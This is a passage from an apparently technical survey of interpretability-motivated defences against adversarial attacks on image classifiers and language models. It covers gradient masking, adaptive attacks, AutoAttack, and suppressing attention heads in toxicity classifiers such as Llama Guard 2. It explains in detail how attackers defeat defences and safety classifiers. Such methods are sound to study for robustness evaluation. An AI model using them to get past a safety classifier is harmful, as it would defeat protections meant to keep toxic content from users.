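*TopKConv* (2021) applied a similar idea to improve both robustness and interpretability. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs in the image. TopKConv limits how many input channels the layer may use to build each output channel. It works alongside Dynamic-K, an earlier method that does much the same for fully connected layers. The reasoning was that a more interpretable network should be more robust because it can rely on features that people understand. The abstract reports a significant gain in robust accuracy with no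 loss of clean accuracy and no adversarial training. It gives interpretability as the reason for the design but reports no measurement of it. If the choice of channels depends on the input, the layer has the same kind of jumps as k-WTA, and its robustness needs the same scrutiny.

A later design, *Top-GAP* (2024), limits the spatial size of the learned representation so that the network relies on a smaller part of the image. To assess interpretability, *Top-GAP* uses the effective receptive field, a map of the pixels that influence an output, and reports that this influence moved from the background towards the object. The map does not show what the network recognises in those pixels.

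*Top-GAP* reports more than 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, with no loss of clean accuracy, while an ordinary network scored zero. The gains on ImageNet were small. The tests also included Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is less likely. But nearly matching adversarial training without losing clean accuracy would be exceptional, and the result needs confirmation from adaptive attacks.

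### Suppressing channels

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) started from the observation that adversarial examples produced larger activations than clean images in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary ResNet-18. The adversarial examples also spread activity more evenly over the layer's 512 channels, including many that clean images of the same class rarely activated. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in activation size, but adversarial examples still activated some of the rarely used channels.

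Their module, CAS, tries to silence those channels. It averages each channel over the image and feeds the averages to a small linear classifier, which learns a weight for every combination of channel and class. The module then multiplies each channel by its weight for one class:

new channel k = old channel k × M(k, class)

During training, the module uses the correct label as the class. At test time the label is unknown, so the module uses the small classifier's prediction. An attack that fools the small classifier therefore makes the module favour the channels that support the wrong class. The training loss adds the small classifier's errors on attacked images to the usual adversarial loss.

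Bai and colleagues reported that CAS consistently improved several kinds of adversarial training. But when Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, using three training methods, three datasets and two networks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower with CAS than without it in all 18 combinations. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CAS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 50.0%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 43.4%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 82.5%. CIFS, another channel-suppressing module from 2021, also did worse than no module in the same 18 comparisons.

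The observation behind CAS may still be correct, since clean and attacked inputs can differ even if suppressing the difference does not help. The analysis counted how often channels were active but did not identify what any of them represented, so it provides little evidence about whether the network became easier to understand.

### Amplifying and attenuating channels

Gonçalves and colleagues proposed a module of their own, called A3, which turns channels down instead of trying to remove them. A small learned layer first divides the channels into two groups by giving each a mask value m close to 0 or 1. Let s₁ be the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total for channels with m = 1. The module then computes

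r = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

scale = r for channels with m = 1, and 1 − r for the others

attenuated activation = z × (1 − scale)

amplified activation = z × (1 + scale)

For example, if s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, r is about 0.67. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by 0.33 and the others by 0.67, which halves the relative weight of the masked group. Amplification multiplies the masked channels by 1.67 and the others by 1.33, which raises the masked group's relative weight by about 25%. The finished network uses only the attenuated version.

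The amplified version serves as a bad example during training. A ranking loss applies whenever the attenuated network's error on an attacked image exceeds the amplified network's error on the clean image:

ranking loss = max(error of attenuated − error of amplified, 0)

A second, contrastive loss pulls the attenuated network's class scores for the clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified scores. The method adds both losses to ordinary adversarial training.

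Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module switched off or set to amplify. These results, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, help to separate the effect of the module from the effect of the training:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
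| Trained with A3, amplifying | 84.2% | 50.4% | 45.9% |
| Trained with A3, attenuating | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

The full method added 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. With the module switched off, 2.4 of those 3.0 points remained. The rescaling added 7.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent benefit seems specific to the weaker test. The other 2.4 points probably come from how the extra losses shape the weights.

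A3 improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 to 4.3 points across all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method. Another module did better in two of the six comparisons on Tiny ImageNet, although Gonçalves and colleagues state that A3 had the best score for every training method. They also ran three checks for gradient masking, with reassuring results. Accuracy fell as they added attack steps and as they raised the budget, and Square Attack was weaker than the attacks that use gradients. None of these checks was an adaptive attack written for A3.

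They list interpretability among the requirements for such a module and describe A3 as a step towards more interpretable models. Their evidence is histograms of activation size and a few heat maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions important to a prediction. In the chosen examples, attenuation shifted the highlighted area from the sky to the aeroplane or ship. The interpretability claim is mostly unsupported, because nobody scored the maps over a whole dataset or asked people to use them.

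### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes only the first stage of an image classifier, making it imitate the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A fixed bank of filters responds to edges of different widths and orientations. Two kinds of non-linear unit, modelled on two types of cell in the cortex, then process the responses, and the model adds random noise like that of real neurons. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet uses the output to classify the image.

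VOneNets were more robust than the networks they were based on and kept most of their clean accuracy. However, the main benchmark combined two different tests, adversarial attacks and common image corruptions such as blur. The noise in VOneNets also complicates any attack, because it changes the gradient from run to run. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers can get round randomised defences in general by averaging the gradient over many runs.

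The filters at the front are easy to interpret because neuroscientists specified them in advance. But the later layers are as opaque as those of any other classifier, and a model's resemblance to the brain is not a measure of its interpretability.

### Monosemantic features and random noise

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether features that are easier to interpret are also more robust. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained by contrastive learning. This method trains the network, without labels, to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar outputs for different images.

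Zhang and colleagues obtained monosemantic features in two ways. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) adds a ReLU to the network's outputs during contrastive training, which prevents negative values. Most outputs then become zero, and each of the rest responds almost entirely to one class. The second method leaves the baseline network unchanged and trains a sparse autoencoder on its outputs, with 256 of 2,048 units active at a time. In every case, they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on top.

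The first test replaced some of the classifier's training labels with random wrong ones. These are the accuracies on correctly labelled images from ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | NCL features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Monosemantic features barely reduced accuracy when the labels were clean and improved it considerably when most labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on images with random noise, on sketches and on photographs with altered textures. Both kinds of monosemantic feature improved accuracy, and the advantage grew as the random noise became stronger.

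None of these tests involves an attacker. Wrong labels do not change the test images, and random noise mostly cancels itself out, unlike an attack of the same size. Resistance to natural changes does not imply resistance to attacks, since a wider bottleneck made the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues more resistant to natural changes but not to attacks.

Zhang and colleagues' theory of label noise also shows how different the two problems can be. Their simplest model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the label indicates which is larger. The monosemantic feature is x₁ alone, and the polysemantic feature is x₁ − x₂, an antipodal pair in one dimension. They prove that when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic feature separates the classes better by their measure.

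Under attack, the order is reversed. A classifier that checks whether the polysemantic feature x₁ − x₂ is positive is always right, and it has no adversarial examples because any change that flips its answer also flips the correct label. A classifier that can read only x₁ has to use a threshold, such as 0.4. If x₁ is 0.41 and x₂ is 0, lowering x₁ to 0.39 changes the prediction but not the correct label. This case is unusual because the label depends on exactly the difference that the polysemantic feature preserves, but it shows that robustness to label noise does not always imply robustness to attack.

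Zhang and colleagues measured interpretability with a score called semantic consistency, which is the share of the images activating a feature that belong to the most common class among them. In a classifier trained with 90% wrong labels, the most active feature had a higher score on correctly classified images than on misclassified ones. But features that match the class labels score higher, and these are also the features a linear classifier needs. A feature that responded to stripes on many kinds of animal would score poorly, although a person could easily recognise it.

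Sparsity could also explain the gains. NCL and the SAE both set small activations to zero, which can remove noise whatever the features represent. A comparison with features that are equally sparse but polysemantic would help to separate the effect of sparsity from that of monosemanticity.

The same question arises in their test on a language model. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, and added ReLUs to the small set of weights that fine-tuning changes. After training on a sentiment task, the model's average score for harmful content was 3.5, compared with 7.9 after ordinary fine-tuning (lower is better). After training on general instructions, the scores were 6.0 and 6.1. They measured how many activations were zero, not whether the units were monosemantic. The test prompts were not attacks optimised against the model.

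### Language models built to be readable

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, designed an architecture for interpretability alone. Researchers usually train an SAE after the language model is finished, so when the SAE lacks a concept, they cannot tell whether the model lacks it too. Takahashi and colleagues made the model itself sparse by keeping only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations in every layer but the last two. They phased in this restriction over the first fifth of training because the models learn better that way.

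Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word or word fragment, so lower is better. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text. Random guessing scores about 25% on either.

| Model | Width | Layers | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% |
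| TopK | 1,024 | 24 | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 58.1% | 32.8% |
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| TopK | 2,048 | 24 | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |

These figures show a substantial loss of performance, although Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the restriction "does not materially degrade" it. A TopK model needed twice the width to match the perplexity of an ordinary model with the same number of layers. At a width of 2,048, an ordinary model with 8 layers did better than a TopK model with 24. Scores on ARC-Easy fell by about half, almost to the level of guessing. The losses were smaller on some other tasks, and the narrower 24-layer TopK model scored slightly higher on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

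In return, the units became more selective. Token entropy, which measures how widely a unit's activity is spread over the vocabulary, was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers and roughly 8 to 9.5 in most layers of the ordinary model. A similar measure based on word meanings fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. Part of the drop may follow directly from the design, since a unit that is usually zero has fewer chances to respond to different words.

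Intervening on single units gives more direct evidence. Takahashi and colleagues labelled units by hand from the words that activated them most, then raised one unit's activation while the model wrote a story. Raising the "work" unit led to a story about a power plant and a challenging project. Raising the "number" unit produced mostly a string of number words, so the intervention controlled the topic but made the text unusable as a story. They could also follow the "work" unit through training because it kept the same position in every layer and at every checkpoint, which SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint would not guarantee.

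Takahashi and colleagues did not test robustness to noise or attacks. The TopK layers have the same kind of jumps as k-WTA, so a failed gradient attack on such a model would be weak evidence of robustness. A useful test would include gradient-free attacks and compare the model with an ordinary one of equal perplexity, because a weaker language model may respond differently to an attack for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

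## Retests with stronger attacks and the cost in clean accuracy

Every robust accuracy in the last two sections is an upper bound, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. When researchers retest published defences with stronger attacks, robust accuracy nearly always falls, sometimes to zero.

### Gradient masking in one variable

Suppose a classifier has a single input x and answers "cat" whenever its score, 10x − 5, is positive. At x = 0.52 the score is 0.2. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 reads off the slope of 10, lowers x to 0.49 and makes the score negative. A designer then adds a step that rounds 10x down to a whole number:

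s(x) = ⌊10x⌋ − 4.5

The score is now 0.5 at x = 0.52 and −0.5 at x = 0.49, so an equally small change to x still produces the wrong answer. But the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. PGD moves x by the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so the attack never leaves its starting point. A tester who relied on PGD would count this input as robust.

An attacker can get around the step by ignoring the slope and comparing the scores at a few nearby points. The attacker can also keep the rounding when computing the score but leave it out when computing the slope, which is then 10 again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned the second method into a general attack on networks with steps in them.

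Masking can also come from the scale of the scores. If the correct class leads its only rival by 2, the rival's probability is about 0.12. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction but lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published network with this problem. A cross-entropy attack left its accuracy at 79.7%, while an attack whose loss ignores scale cut it to 41.2%. PGD can fail even when the design is differentiable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a smooth front end that kept 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD but were fully breakable.

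This error is especially likely with gradient penalties because they shrink the gradient that PGD follows. A network can keep the penalty low by becoming flat at the training images but steep just beyond them. Top-k layers are a many-dimensional version of the step function, and their output jumps wherever a new unit enters the top k.

### The first audits

Athalye and colleagues retested nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' authors claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the network, but did not prove it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps like the one above. Others were random, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next, and the remedy was to average the gradient over many runs. The rest passed the image through a long loop of computations in which gradients vanished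 or exploded. Six of the seven failed completely and one partly. These are the cases for which Athalye and colleagues give both figures:

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed robust accuracy | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression and patching | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
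| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and their claimed robustness held up. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Combining adversarial training with the pixel encoding kept only 30%, so the encoding made it worse. The encoding's designers had trained the network on a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

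By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen of these defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation function that Xiao and colleagues designed to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, at least ten times as many as in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They plotted the scores along a random direction and found plateaus separated by jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the input. Their final attack smoothed out the plateaus by averaging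 the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Robust accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network, and from about 50% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training with ordinary ReLUs would have protected the network much better.

### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may design different ones. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give every defence the same strong minimum test. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

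- a version of PGD that follows the cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far;
- the same method with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction;
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses only the model's outputs.

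In its basic form, the scale-free loss is

−(z_y − largest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom alike, so the loss stays the same.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13. Several of the networks came from the families of defences discussed earlier. These results are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

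| Training | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Penalty on departures from linearity (Qin and colleagues) | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Penalty on curvature (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Input gradients trained to resemble images (Chan and colleagues) | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% |
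| k-WTA with adversarial training (Xiao and colleagues) | 79.3% | 52.4% | 18.5% |

Networks trained with the linearity and curvature penalties kept almost all of their reported robustness when retested. Both penalties reduce the error of the linear approximation to the loss, which a plain gradient penalty ignores. Qin and colleagues had also tested their network unusually thoroughly, with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which explains why AutoAttack found no new weaknesses.

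Chan and colleagues' network is the most informative case for interpretability because they trained it directly for readable gradients. A weak test, rather than gradient masking, probably inflated its original score. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, which follows the gradient, cut accuracy to 2.1%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left it at 71.4%. The network's gradients were therefore useful to an attacker.

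AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of k-WTA. FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than the three attacks that do, a classic sign of gradient masking. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) restarted Square Attack 30 times and reduced robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%, still well above the 0.16% under the adaptive attack. After this case, the maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by AutoAttack, added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. They also exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, since no standard test is reliable for them.

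### Readable attacks on a weak defence

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which is that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Their classifier receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It then combines predictions from many of its layers using a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop any one layer from dominating. An attack on the classifier that starts from a blank image produces a recognisable picture of the target class.

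Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. They describe the first result as needing no extra data, but the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, an advantage that many competing networks lacked.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence with its released code. They first checked the original attack by altering the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found only 60% of them. They then built a stronger attack in stages:

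| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, transferred to the full defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

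The key step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average in a copy of the defence. This copy had informative gradients, and many of the examples that fooled it also fooled the full defence. The tests used only 100 images, but the resulting uncertainty of two or three points is small compared with the falls of 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. The larger and adversarially trained versions were not public, so their higher scores remain untested.

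An earlier version of the retest reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that each round of the attack measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. After 20 rounds, a perturbation could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the mistake, and the table gives the corrected figures. Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

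Fort also objects that some successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. When given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If an attack changes the content of an image, it is unfair to count the result as a model error. But two chosen images are not enough to tell how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable. They conclude that interpretable gradients do not reliably indicate robustness. An earlier defence called ME-Net also had interpretable gradients but low robustness, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 40.8% to 18.2%.

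### What a sound test includes

A retest should start with an adaptive attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this the most important part of any evaluation and considers tests without it to be of very limited use. If the defence is an added component, such as CrossMax or a channel mask, the tester can remove or smooth that component, attack the simpler network and try the resulting adversarial examples on the full one. A gradient penalty has no such component, so the tester has to vary the loss, the starting points and the number of steps instead. The tester should also run AutoAttack so that results can be compared between papers.

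The tester should also raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero, because a plateau before that point means the attack is failing. A transfer check can expose masking when examples made for another network work better than direct attacks. Failed transfers prove little because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues also miss some cases of masking.

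A fair comparison also needs a baseline network with similar clean accuracy, because many methods can gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy. Both networks should also have had the same data and computing time, since more of either improves adversarial training.

The ImageNet gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues comes closest to meeting these standards. It was tested with AutoAttack and a transfer check, and compared with a baseline that had the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the attack budget rose to 32/255, and stayed within ten points of adversarial training throughout. However, no independent group has tested it with an adaptive attack. The channel-rescaling module A3 passed several checks for masking, but it has not been tested with an attack designed around its rescaling step.

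*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports similar checks for a method that changes how a trained network runs. Accuracy fell only slightly when AutoAttack used twice as many gradient steps and ten restarts instead of one. Square Attack was weaker than the full AutoAttack, as expected when gradients are informative. The same checks revealed gradient masking in two competing test-time defences.

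### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Most robust networks classify clean images less accurately than ordinary ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which any robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is random noise with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is only faintly related to the label.

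With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak input is nearly useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak input against the label, which changes the mean to −0.03y and reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first input has a clean and robust accuracy of 95%, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

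No classifier can combine the advantages of both. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

If the first input is right 95% of the time (p = 95%), a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. To exceed 95% on clean data, the classifier has to let the weak inputs overrule the first input in the 5% of cases where it is wrong. An attacker can make the other 95% look the same as those cases, which limits robust accuracy to the 1% clean error rate multiplied by 95/5, or 19%.

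The weak inputs are non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The theorem covers every classifier, so more data or a larger network would not help on this problem. Photographs may be different. If their robust features determine the label 99.9% of the time, the same formula does not limit the robust accuracy of a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. On this view, the gap in practice exists mainly because robust features are hard to learn, and more data and capacity should shrink it.

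Croce and colleagues concluded that extra data eased the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, but that every highly robust network still lost noticeable clean accuracy. In an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 network trained with extra real images had 92.2% clean and 66.6% robust accuracy. The best network trained without them, which was deeper and used a million synthetic images, had 88.5% and 64.6%.

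*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary models and all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while that of the best ordinary model rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 points to 14. Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in architecture and training data. Compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, the robust ImageNet models lost 8.5 points on average. This may understate the loss, because Bunzel used the original training recipes for some ordinary networks instead of newer, better ones.

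Besides lowering clean accuracy, adversarial training can make a network's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were underconfident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, although a simple rescaling of the scores removed much of the difference.

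### Current standings

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) set the previous CIFAR-10 record, with about 74% robust accuracy at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves relating robustness to model size, data and computing power, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. From a small test, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks produce images that no longer match their labels. This gives Fort's objection some support, but the limit is far above the robust accuracy of any current network.

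The best entries in Bunzel's comparison are as follows. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

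All four use MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues (2024) apply to networks after adversarial training to suppress small deviations of each feature from its average. On CIFAR-10 it raised the robust accuracy of the network from the scaling study from 73.7% to 75.3%, and on ImageNet it raised another network's from 59.6% to 62.1%. The threshold has zero slope for the features it suppresses, so AutoAttack results are weaker evidence for these gains than for those from the underlying adversarial training.

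Defences that came from interpretability research are well behind these leaders. A3, for example, reached 47.3% on CIFAR-10, though most of the difference is probably due to network size and training data. Comparisons with adversarial training on the same network are more informative. A3 added 3.0 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy, while the ImageNet gradient penalty fell 4.5 points short of adversarial training. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training.

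## Trials on language models that act on located components

Most of the defences so far change a whole network or layer. In some work on language models, researchers instead locate a component that attacks exploit, change it and test the model again.

### Tracing errors to one attention head

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) showed how to locate such a component in GPT-2 Small. The model's task is to predict the third letter of an acronym from its three words and first two letters, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

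An attention head lets a model use information from earlier words while it processes the current one. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. To find the important ones, García-Carrasco and colleagues ran the model on a prompt with a different third word, then copied one head's activations from that run into the run on the original prompt. They counted the head as important if this greatly reduced the correct letter's lead over the highest-scoring wrong letter. This method, activation patching, identified heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10, where the first number is the layer. Further tests suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

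The researchers then used an automated search to collect 1,000 examples in which the third word made the model answer wrongly. Words beginning with A or S were far more common in these examples than in the original data. On the A words, all three heads pushed the model away from the correct letter. Head 10.10 had the strongest effect and consistently pushed it towards Q.

García-Carrasco and colleagues did not test a repair. Switching off head 10.10 would probably harm performance on ordinary acronyms, because the head is important for those too. Their examples also differ from usual adversarial examples, since the search replaces a whole word, which can change the correct letter. The examples reveal inputs that the circuit handles badly, but not how a small change causes it to fail.

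### Switching off heads in toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked classifiers that label text as toxic or non-toxic, then set the output of each attention head to zero in turn. They ranked the heads by how much this reduced the loss on successfully attacked texts. Their defence keeps the outputs of the top-ranked heads at zero whenever the model runs, and needs no retraining.

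They describe six pairs of model and dataset but report suppression results for five. For four of these, they trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, on Jigsaw (comments written by people) and ToxiGen (machine-generated statements about minority groups). The fifth pair is Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, on ToxiGen. They excluded Llama Guard 2 from the Jigsaw tests because its safety categories do not cover ordinary rudeness.

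The table compares three methods: switching off two heads, adversarial training, and adding attacked texts to the training data. The original models classified at most 0.2% of the attacked texts correctly.

| Model and dataset | Original: clean | Heads off: clean | Heads off: attacked | Adversarial training: attacked | Added texts: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 94.7% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
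| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% | 93.9% | 73.1% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 81.4% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 85.5% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 58.9% |

Suppression did best on Jigsaw, where added texts lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and worst on ToxiGen, where they did not lower it. For Llama Guard 2, switching off one head raised accuracy on attacked texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. The abstract reports a drop in clean accuracy of at most 0.6 points for this result too, but according to the limitations section, the study did not measure this drop.

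On Jigsaw, the head that attacks exploited most was also the most important one for clean texts, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga concluded that it detects toxicity. The gains may therefore have a less encouraging explanation, since a classifier without its toxicity detector labels more texts non-toxic. Over 90% of the attacked Jigsaw texts were harmless, so most successful attacks had made a harmless comment look toxic. A bias towards "non-toxic" corrects those errors automatically.

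Their own test with different shares of toxic texts supports this explanation. These are the results for RoBERTa on Jigsaw with two heads off, in percentage points:

| Share of toxic texts | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on attacked texts | 87.1 | 67.6 | 48.6 | 29.6 | 9.9 |
| Accuracy from always answering "non-toxic" | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Loss on clean texts | 1.7 | 10.9 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 36.9 |

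The first two rows are nearly the same. They imply that the suppressed model corrected about 97% of the attacked non-toxic comments and almost none of the toxic ones, while its accuracy on clean toxic comments fell by about 41 points. BERT shows the same pattern on Jigsaw. The defence did not help with toxic text that passes as harmless, which is moderators' main worry. The drop in clean accuracy looked small in the main comparison only because so few of the comments were toxic.

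The smaller gains on ToxiGen are more credible. By the same calculation, the suppressed RoBERTa corrected about 40% of the attacked toxic statements and 26% of the non-toxic ones.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested the suppressed models on texts that had already fooled the original model, rather than attacking the suppressed models directly. Almost any change to the original model would correct some of those texts. When they chose heads using half of the texts and tested them on the other half, the results changed by no more than one point. The choice of heads therefore doesn't depend on particular examples, but an attacker who knows about the suppression could still look for new examples that fool the suppressed model.

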